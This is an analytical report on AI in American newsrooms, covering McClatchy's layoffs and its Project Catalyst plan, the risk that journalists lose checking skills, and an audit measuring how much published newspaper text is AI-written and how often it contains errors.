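Smaller staffs could leave editors less time to check each story. Suppose every reporter files one story a day and each editor has six hours to read copy. If the number of reporters per editor rises from 4.5 to eight, the time per story falls from 80 minutes to 45. If the editor also has to review two AI versions of each story, that leaves 15 minutes per text. If the newsroom has only one editor, reporters have to edit one another on the editor's day off.

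Good review depends on time, independence and expertise, and the layoffs reduced all three. The table pairs some of the losses with checks they probably make harder. The Lexington details come from WKYU (2026), the Charlotte details from the union, and the rest from Mills Rodrigo.

| Newspaper | Among those laid off | What is now harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho Statesman | Three of four editors | Anything that needs a second editor's opinion |
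| Tacoma News Tribune | The reporter for city hall and local schools | Whether a summary of a council meeting misses the main point |
| Charlotte Observer | The only data reporter | Figures and charts in other people's stories |
| Tri-City Herald | The only Spanish-speaking reporter | Names and quotations from interviews in Spanish |
| Lexington Herald-Leader | The politics editor and the city government reporter | Whether a phrase favours one side |

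Local knowledge matters because AI often makes errors that an outsider would miss. Union members at McClatchy's Washington papers reviewed dozens of published AI-generated lists and found errors in many of them, according to The Stranger. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston. The union was bargaining over AI and had a reason to look for faults, but anyone who covers the Tacoma area can confirm this error. McClatchy had promised on its public AI page that people reviewed all such work before publication.

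The layoffs may also have removed the reporters who wrote the original stories, who are the best people to review the AI versions. When the tool adapts a story by someone who has left, the remaining staff may not have that reporter's notes.

AI may not have caused these cuts. A person close to the decision told The New York Times that they were about "business performance in some areas". Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, wrote to staff that the company had protected its investment in local reporters for five years, measured the results and found that subscriber interest didn't justify it. A few months earlier, McClatchy had defended its record by saying that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before. It had also closed its Washington bureau and its real-time news operation in November 2025, according to Status.

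Farmer's argument has merit, because a paper without subscribers can't pay anyone to check its stories. But subscriber interest measures only part of what a specialist contributes. The data reporter in Charlotte helped the whole newsroom with numbers. If the company counted only the readers of that reporter's own stories, it overlooked the errors the reporter kept out of colleagues' stories.

Other companies have lost reviewers without any obvious link to AI. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Chattanooga Times Free Press let all its top editors go at once. An editor who then resigned in protest said the staff had no idea how they would get the paper out. The Associated Press told ten photo editors that they would lose their jobs during 2026.

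### Project Catalyst

On 6 November, McClatchy's executives presented a restructuring plan called Project Catalyst at a virtual staff meeting. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would take "repeated tasks off of humans", put AI agents into the daily workflow and automate "non-core as well as core functions". He said it might also provide the cash to keep the business afloat (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*).

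The company is launching four websites, on true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport, which carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content. It already runs about a dozen AI tools, including some that forecast revenue and identify subscribers who may cancel. Tools like these hardly affect the editorial checks, because a mistaken revenue forecast doesn't mislead readers. If the core functions that Dorsey wants to automate include editing, the checks would be affected much more.

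Paid digital subscriptions and visits to McClatchy's sites had fallen sharply, and debt payments consumed much of the company's profit. Abu-Fadel reports that Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, compared the debt to a mortgage, which a borrower must repay to keep the home. McClatchy had earlier told the Idaho union that the layoffs weren't due to an inability to pay wages. Both can be true, since a company may be able to pay its staff now and still need to cut costs to repay its lenders.

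Tony Hunter, the chief executive, argued that trusted local brands remained an advantage and that the market would keep rewarding credible content. If he is right, McClatchy has a commercial reason to protect the checks that made its papers credible. But readers may take years to notice that a paper's checks have weakened, while McClatchy's lenders want to be paid now. Executives said little about local news at the meeting, and Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington State NewsGuild, said she and her colleagues wondered why they had been invited.

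Some outlets start out with almost no staff. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that now use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. Daily News, which supplies AI-written town papers, lets one person automate a newsroom's writing, publishing and marketing, according to Columbia Journalism Review, so that person is the only one who might question the software's output.

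### The Catch-22

Layoffs can remove a newsroom's expertise in a day. Reisjå and Løvlie are concerned that extensive use of AI may also weaken it gradually, even though newsrooms rely on that expertise to catch AI errors. They call this problem the "GenAI Catch-22".

Suppose a political reporter stops reading party programmes and instead asks an AI tool what they contain. At first, the reporter remembers the old programmes well enough to notice a strange answer. After a few elections, that knowledge is out of date, and a new colleague has never read a whole programme. Both now catch fewer errors than the reporter once did, so they may conclude that the tool has improved and rely on it for more.

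Reisjå and Løvlie base the argument on Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. An operator who once ran a process by hand now mostly watches a machine run it, and loses skill through lack of practice. But the operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill. Automating the easy part of the work can therefore make the remaining part harder.

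The comparison with newsrooms is imperfect. A failing industrial plant often sets off an alarm, whereas a false sentence in a news story looks like all the others, so an editor needs skill even to notice it. But journalists who use AI for some tasks still practise related skills, and which skills they keep depends largely on which tasks the newsroom hands over. A reporter who lets software draft the story about a council but interviews its members will probably still notice when a quotation sounds wrong.

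Beginners may have the most to lose. Rewriting press releases is dull, but after a few months of it trainees learn where companies tend to hide awkward figures. They also learn when an editor sends their copy back. The student journalists in the study by Wang and colleagues needed fewer corrections as the weeks went by, but an editor reviewed every video, and one editor with eight reporters has much less time to teach.

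Reisjå and Løvlie argue that AI use could erode journalists' skills, but their interviews don't measure this. The intern who missed the slanted phrase in TV2's quiz had never known much about economic policy, so she hadn't lost a skill. Skill loss could begin when newsrooms give beginners such work to do with AI, but the study followed the newsrooms for only ten months.

A direct test would have journalists check faulty drafts without AI, and do so again a year or two later. If heavy users of AI got worse while similar colleagues who seldom used it did not, that would be good evidence of skill loss. The test would also need to include beginners, since people who never acquired a skill can't show a decline in it.

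### Whether AI frees time

The Reuters Institute's British survey from late 2024 doesn't support the usual answer to these worries, that AI takes over drudgery and gives journalists more time for reporting. Journalists who used AI more often were more likely to say they worked on low-level tasks too frequently. They were no happier with the time they had for complex and creative work, such as investigations and in-depth interviews. The people most satisfied with that time didn't use AI at all.

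One explanation is that AI creates low-level tasks, including writing prompts, cleaning data and checking output. Another is that journalists with too much routine work turn to AI for help. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because its data come from a single point in time.

Suppose one reporter has four hours of routine work a day and AI reduces it to three, while a colleague who doesn't use AI has always had two. A one-time survey would show the AI user doing more routine work, even though AI had saved that reporter an hour. To detect the saving, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they started using the tools.

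Workload and AI use may go together. In the survey, 62% of journalists who produced work in five or more formats, such as text, video and graphics, used AI at least monthly, compared with 48% of those who worked in one format. The researchers suggest that journalists may be using AI to cope with the pressure of working in many formats, or that AI may be enabling them to take on more formats. If the second explanation is right, the saved time has gone into more production. The tools have improved since 2024, so they may save more time now.

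### Where the saved time went

Dagbladet is one of the clearer cases of saved time going to better work. The journalist who made its quiz said he now spent much less time on stories taken from other outlets and could work more on his own projects. This is one person's account, and he also used AI for the initial research on those projects, calling it "a bulldozer to create a platform to stand on". But he could use the hours he saved for his own work, which many reporters with an output target can't do.

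At a 2025 conference of news executives, an editor said their newsroom used AI to turn press releases into short articles, and had human editors control the quality, so that journalists could do more original reporting (Fortune, 2025). The conference rules kept the editor anonymous, so outsiders can't compare the claim with what the newsroom published.

The Plain Dealer in Cleveland uses AI to draft news stories so that its reporters can put reporting ahead of writing, and Poynter notes that the paper has repeatedly drawn criticism for using it. According to Intelligibberish's *The 184-Year-Old Newspaper Using AI to Write Its Stories* (2026), the writer Dante Ciampaglia has defended the arrangement as a modern version of the rewrite desk, where specialists turned reporters' raw material into polished copy. The comparison is fair for the writing, but a rewrite specialist was also a second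 person who might ask the reporter whether a detail made sense. With an AI draft, the reporter has to spot the problem alone or leave it to an editor.

AI can also help reporters find leads. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, built AI tools to search data about the state legislature for inconsistencies and unusual behaviour. These tools don't generate text. CalMatters sends the results as tips to reporters across the state, who can follow them up, according to CapRadio (2026). A false tip wastes some of a reporter's time, but it reaches readers only if the reporter fails to check it.

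*Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that a tool at the newspaper publisher Reach found a local story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document about a mill due for demolition. The Independent's sixfold figure refers to economic productivity, so it doesn't show whether its editors spent more time checking.

The gains are sometimes small. Nicole Blanchard, an investigative reporter at the Idaho Statesman whom McClatchy had appointed an "AI champion", used AI to list every guest on a podcast that had interviewed the state's governor. She was delighted with the result but told Columbia Journalism Review that she hadn't found much else very useful.

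Newsrooms can also take on more work before AI has saved them any time, as NRK did when it enlarged its election quiz because it expected AI to do much of the work. It is safer to reserve some of the saved time for checking before raising any target. If an AI transcript saves the library reporter two hours, the desk editor could set aside the first twenty minutes for replaying the quotations and calling the clerk.

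## What audits of published news show

Outsiders can't see whether an editor set aside time for checking, but they can examine what the newsroom published. If norms and reputation limit what journalists hand over to AI, AI-written text should be rarest at papers with strong editing, under the bylines of people who write for a living, and in stories where a mistake could hurt someone, such as crime reports.

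Audits can show where journalists used AI to write, but not whether they relied on it too much. A reporter may have checked every line of an AI draft before publishing it, and an audit for AI text would miss a chatbot's false explanation that a reporter had reworded. Only fact-checking can show whether errors got through.

### How the newspaper audit worked

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and seven colleagues started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that still had a working RSS feed, an automatic list of new articles. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed, collecting 186,507 in total.

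They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It divides a text into segments, estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each one, and labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%. A mixed label doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote some of the paragraphs itself or heavily polished ones the reporter had written.

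### How far to trust the detector

Pangram's makers say it wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000. Russell and colleagues checked this on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the audit's 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms.

The real number may be higher, because polished opinion pieces in national papers differ from a small local paper's routine copy. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three other detectors and noted that some of the flagged broadcast and radio items were weather forecasts or subscription adverts, which probably came from old-fashioned templates.

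Russell and colleagues also ran 1,000 of their articles through a rival detector, GPTZero. It agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 articles Pangram had labeled human-written, but on only 392 of the 500 it had labeled AI-generated. If GPTZero were right every time, the audit's total of articles containing AI text would go up. About 2,100 articles labeled AI-generated would be human-written, but about 3,400 labeled human-written would contain AI text, because Pangram labeled far more articles human-written than AI-generated.

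The overall share is therefore more reliable than the result for any single article, and an editor shouldn't discipline a reporter based on a detector's result alone. A result can still be a good reason to ask the reporter about AI use. Pangram scored Stanley Druckenmiller's Wall Street Journal column as 100% AI, and he confirmed that he had used AI to write it (Welch, 2026, *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*).

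Four of the audit's eight authors work for Pangram, according to the university's news site, Maryland Today. Pangram sells the detector and benefits if people believe that AI text is common and that its product can find it. The comparison with GPTZero eases this concern somewhat, and Ansari and colleagues also found a similar pattern without using Pangram.

### Where the AI text appears

The main contrasts all run in the direction that the norms would predict.

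| | Less AI text | More AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Print circulation | Over 100,000: 1.7% | Under 100,000: 9.3% |
| Owner | Hearst, Nash Holdings: under 1% | Boone Newsmedia, CherryRoad Media: over 15% |
| Subject | War and conflict: 4.3%; crime and justice: 5.2% | Weather: 27.7% |
| Section of three national papers | News: 0.71% | Opinion: 4.56% |

The difference by size is much smaller when each newspaper counts once, however many articles it publishes. The average share is then 5.0% at the 24 large papers and 8.5% at the 750 smaller ones. The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal publish many articles with very little AI text, which probably lowers the article-based figure for large papers.

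Even those averages exaggerate the difference between typical papers. The median share was 1.8% at large papers and 2.9% at smaller ones, a difference that was not significant in a rank-based test. Most small papers publish little AI text, but a minority publish a lot. In one extreme case, the Argonaut was entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters, so it had no journalists for editorial norms to restrain.

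Many small papers keep AI text out with few editors, which weakens the claim that strong editing is what keeps it out. Their journalists may regard writing as their job, or may never have tried a chatbot. The audit had circulation figures for only about half of the papers, mostly from 2019.

The low figure for Hearst is more informative because its reporters can get AI summaries of public meetings from its Assembly tool. If reporters followed the company's advice to go back to the source, we would expect their articles to contain almost no AI text. However, the figure would be just as low if a reporter took the whole angle of a story from an Assembly summary and wrote it up by hand.

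Boone had the highest rate of any owner, 20.9%, according to Maryland Today. Its papers used AI across many subjects, including in 67.7% of their science and technology articles. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com and PennLive, concentrated its use in weather reports, 81% of which Pangram flagged. Press Gazette found a PennLive weather story with a note disclosing that generative AI had produced the first draft and that staff had reviewed and edited it. Because owners decide which tools to buy, these differences may reflect management's choices more than what journalists think is proper.

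The contrast between weather and crime also fits the norms, since few reporters would feel that a forecast needs their personal judgement. Health fits less well, because Pangram flagged 11.7% of health articles, more than twice the rate for crime, even though bad medical information can also hurt people. Either journalists are less protective of health coverage than they should be, or something other than their sense of risk determines where they use AI.

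### Columnists and guests

The best evidence that reputation matters comes from comparing the opinion and news pages within each of the three national papers. The two sections share an owner, a budget and a masthead, so a lack of money can't easily explain why opinion pieces had more than six times as much AI text as news articles. The gap was widest at The Washington Post (5.51% in opinion against 0.55% in news) and narrowest at The New York Times (2.94% against 1.80%).

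Most opinion writers with a flagged article were occasional contributors, especially politicians, executives and scientists. Regular columnists had flag rates below 0.5%, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about bylines and reputation.

Columnists and guest writers differ in more than reputation. Columnists are good at writing and presumably enjoy it, whereas a busy executive might otherwise have asked an aide for a draft, so for some guests AI may have replaced a ghostwriter rather than their own effort. The share of opinion pieces with AI text also rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, so whatever holds writers back has not stopped AI use from growing.

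Long careers don't always prevent heavy AI use. Russell and colleagues collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles in the audit. Nine of the ten had been working for at least a decade. The share of the collected articles with AI text was close to zero before ChatGPT, 15.7% in 2023 and 40.4% in 2025.

Two people produced about three-quarters of the flagged articles in that last year. One of them, with more than 25 years' experience, had 519 of 576 articles flagged. The researchers picked the ten because they used AI, so the group doesn't represent reporters in general, but it does show that a reporter with decades of experience can come to use AI in nearly every story. None of the ten told readers they used AI. The researchers emailed those with a public address and got no replies.

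### What readers were told

Disclosure was almost as rare in the wider audit. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and in 193 of them the author said nothing about AI. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* reports that the five disclosures in an earlier round of 100 articles were all on weather or air-quality items, which are probably the stories where readers mind AI least.

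Most of these papers had no public AI policy. The New York Post and The Michigan Daily ban AI-generated content, but each had a flagged article in the sample. The detector may have been wrong, or the text may have come from someone outside the paper, so the flags don't establish that a reporter broke the ban.

### Counting the errors

To look for the consequences of unchecked AI text, Russell and colleagues then fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones.

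Several of the errors would have been easy to catch. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News report on a board of commissioners meeting don't appear in the transcript, although some resemble what people said. A reporter could have found this out by replaying the recording. The Advocate-Messenger published an article about its own history that said the paper comes out in print five days a week, when it comes out twice a week. Anyone who worked there would have known this, so it is hard to believe that a colleague read the article attentively.

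If both samples were representative, they would imply the following totals for the whole audit. The ranges account for sampling error, since only 100 articles of each type were checked.

| Pangram's label | Articles | Share with errors in the sample | Estimated articles with errors | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 9,800 | 41% | 4,000 | 3,100–5,000 |
| Human-written | 169,400 | 5% | 8,500 | 3,600–18,900 |
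| Mixed | 7,300 | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |

On these figures, people wrote about two-thirds of the faulty articles because they wrote most of the news. AI-generated articles made up 5% of the output but about a third of the faulty articles. If they had been as accurate as the human-written ones, about 500 of them would have contained errors instead of 4,000.

Those 3,500 extra articles are the closest thing available to a count of over-reliance in published news, but they are only a rough estimate. The two samples were not matched by topic or outlet. If AI text is most common at newspapers that check all their articles poorly, the human-written articles in those newspapers may also have more errors than average. If 15% of them contained an error, the AI articles would be nearly three times as likely to contain one, rather than eight times.

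About 41% of human-written articles at those papers would need to contain errors to account for the whole difference. That seems unlikely, so some of the difference is probably due to AI text that nobody checked properly. AI tools have improved since the summer of 2025, so the same check today might find fewer errors, although editors might also be checking less carefully.

### Money, templates and press releases

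Lack of money could produce many of the same contrasts as weak norms. A rich paper can pay people to write and edit, so its low rate of AI text may reflect its budget rather than its journalists' beliefs. Keierleber reports that executives at McClatchy, where subscriptions have fallen and debt is heavy, told staff in November 2026 that the company's traditional local journalism was no longer a viable business. Reporters at such a company can object to AI articles on principle, and the company can still publish them.

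Editorial norms and money are hard to separate as explanations because newspapers have to pay editors for the time it takes to enforce norms. But money doesn't easily explain the difference between guest writers and columnists at the same newspaper, so that comparison deserves more weight than the one between large and small papers.

Money may also help explain why Pangram flagged 31.0% of non-English articles, most of them in Spanish, but only 8.0% of English ones. A small bilingual outlet may have no one available to give articles a second reading. McClatchy has since made deep cuts to the writing staff of El Nuevo Herald, its Spanish-language paper in Miami, according to Mills Rodrigo. Machine translation doesn't seem to be the cause of the higher rate. When Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram generally became less likely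 to flag them.

Templates can explain the high figure for weather but very little of the total. Weather stories made up 0.76% of the audit, or about 1,400 articles. Even if Pangram had flagged all of them by mistake, more than 90% of the flagged articles would remain. Russell and colleagues also used opinion pieces from 2022 to test whether Pangram is biased towards certain topics, and found no significant difference between topics. That test was weak because Pangram had flagged only five pieces, and almost none of the opinion pieces were about the weather.

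Press releases are a more serious complication. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that Pangram found AI text in 48% of the releases companies sent through the distributor PR Newswire in June 2026, roughly double the rate a year earlier. A small newspaper that reprints such a release will publish AI text even if nobody on its staff has ever used a chatbot. This might partly explain the high rates in health and in science and technology, subjects on which companies and universities issue many releases.

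AI text can also get into carefully reported stories through quotations. Russell and colleagues ran long quotations through the detector separately. Among human-written articles that contained a long quotation, 3.4% had one that looked AI-generated. The Calexico Chronicle, for example, quoted a statement, probably written with AI, about a grant for greener school grounds. The reporter may have copied it accurately, so an editor who asked "How do you know?" would get a good answer. The editor might also need to ask whether the official ever spoke the words.

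The audit can't detect whether AI shaped a story if it didn't supply the wording. In the British survey, more journalists used AI every month for story research than for first drafts. Strong disapproval of AI writing could keep a newsroom's flagged share near zero even while its reporters let chatbots pick their angles. A low share is therefore good evidence of a norm against AI prose, but poor evidence of one against delegating judgement.

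### Other measurements

Ansari and colleagues studied more than 40,000 earlier articles, published from 2020 to November 2024. About 16,800 were opinion pieces from 25 major, local and college news outlets, and the rest came from local newspapers, television, radio and other broadcasters. They counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of their three detectors agreed. This rule reduces false alarms but misses articles that AI only partly wrote.

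After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-generated opinion pieces rose about tenfold at local outlets and almost ninefold at college papers. It rose least at major outlets, and the researchers suggest that editorial oversight, stricter standards or explicit policies may explain this. A large multiple can reflect a small increase when the starting share is close to zero, and some of the samples were small, with only 301 pieces from college papers for 2024. The agreement with the later audit is still useful, because a flaw specific to Pangram couldn't have caused it.

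In the AI-written opinion pieces, the first 40% of sentences scored highest for likely AI authorship and the last 20% scored lowest, which suggests that writers often had AI start a piece and finished it themselves. A writer who does this may feel like the author by the end, even though the AI-written opening has usually determined what the argument is about.

Comparisons with the rest of the web are mixed. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite estimated AI had primarily generated close to half of online news articles, blog posts and listicles, a share that had barely moved for over a year. The newspapers' rate looks much lower, but many of the articles Graphite counted probably come from sites that exist to attract search traffic and have never employed an editor. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*,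 reports that one in ten of 10,000 randomly chosen web pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in July 2026, which is close to the newspapers' rate from the summer before. However, a random web page may be a shop listing or a club's opening hours, so it isn't a good standard for journalism.

Evidence on newspapers in 2026 is patchier and comes mostly from McClatchy papers. Mills Rodrigo reports that a technical analysis by Straight Arrow News found that AI-generated content made up as much as 20% of articles on the websites of the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. *Here's How Kansas City Star Slowly Transitions Into AI Slop* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) quotes Dan Margolies, a journalist and former Star employee, who wrote that a detection company had put the Star's share at up to 12% between June and August 2026. Both figures are upper estimates, and differences in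 timing or method could explain the gap.

Even the lower estimate is above the 2025 average for small papers, although the McClatchy papers are well-known city papers with a long tradition of editing. Their reporters still objected to AI text, as the byline strike showed, but management had introduced a tool to produce more of it. The McClatchy articles did often carry a notice about AI, unlike nearly all those in the 2025 disclosure check.

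A text that carries a notice can still be inaccurate. The Stranger reported that some AI-generated lists at McClatchy's Washington papers credited the Tri-City Herald with material that local organisations had written to promote themselves. The material was on the Herald's website, so a reviewer who checked only whether the link worked would have approved it.

Russell and colleagues promised to keep their audit up to date, and in June 2026 they announced on their website, AI News Audit (2025), that they had added articles published up to 12 June and switched to a newer version of Pangram. They did not announce a new overall rate, so the 9.1% from the summer of 2025 remains their headline figure. They also ran the old articles through the new version, which will let them compare the two years without mistaking a more sensitive detector for a rise in AI writing.
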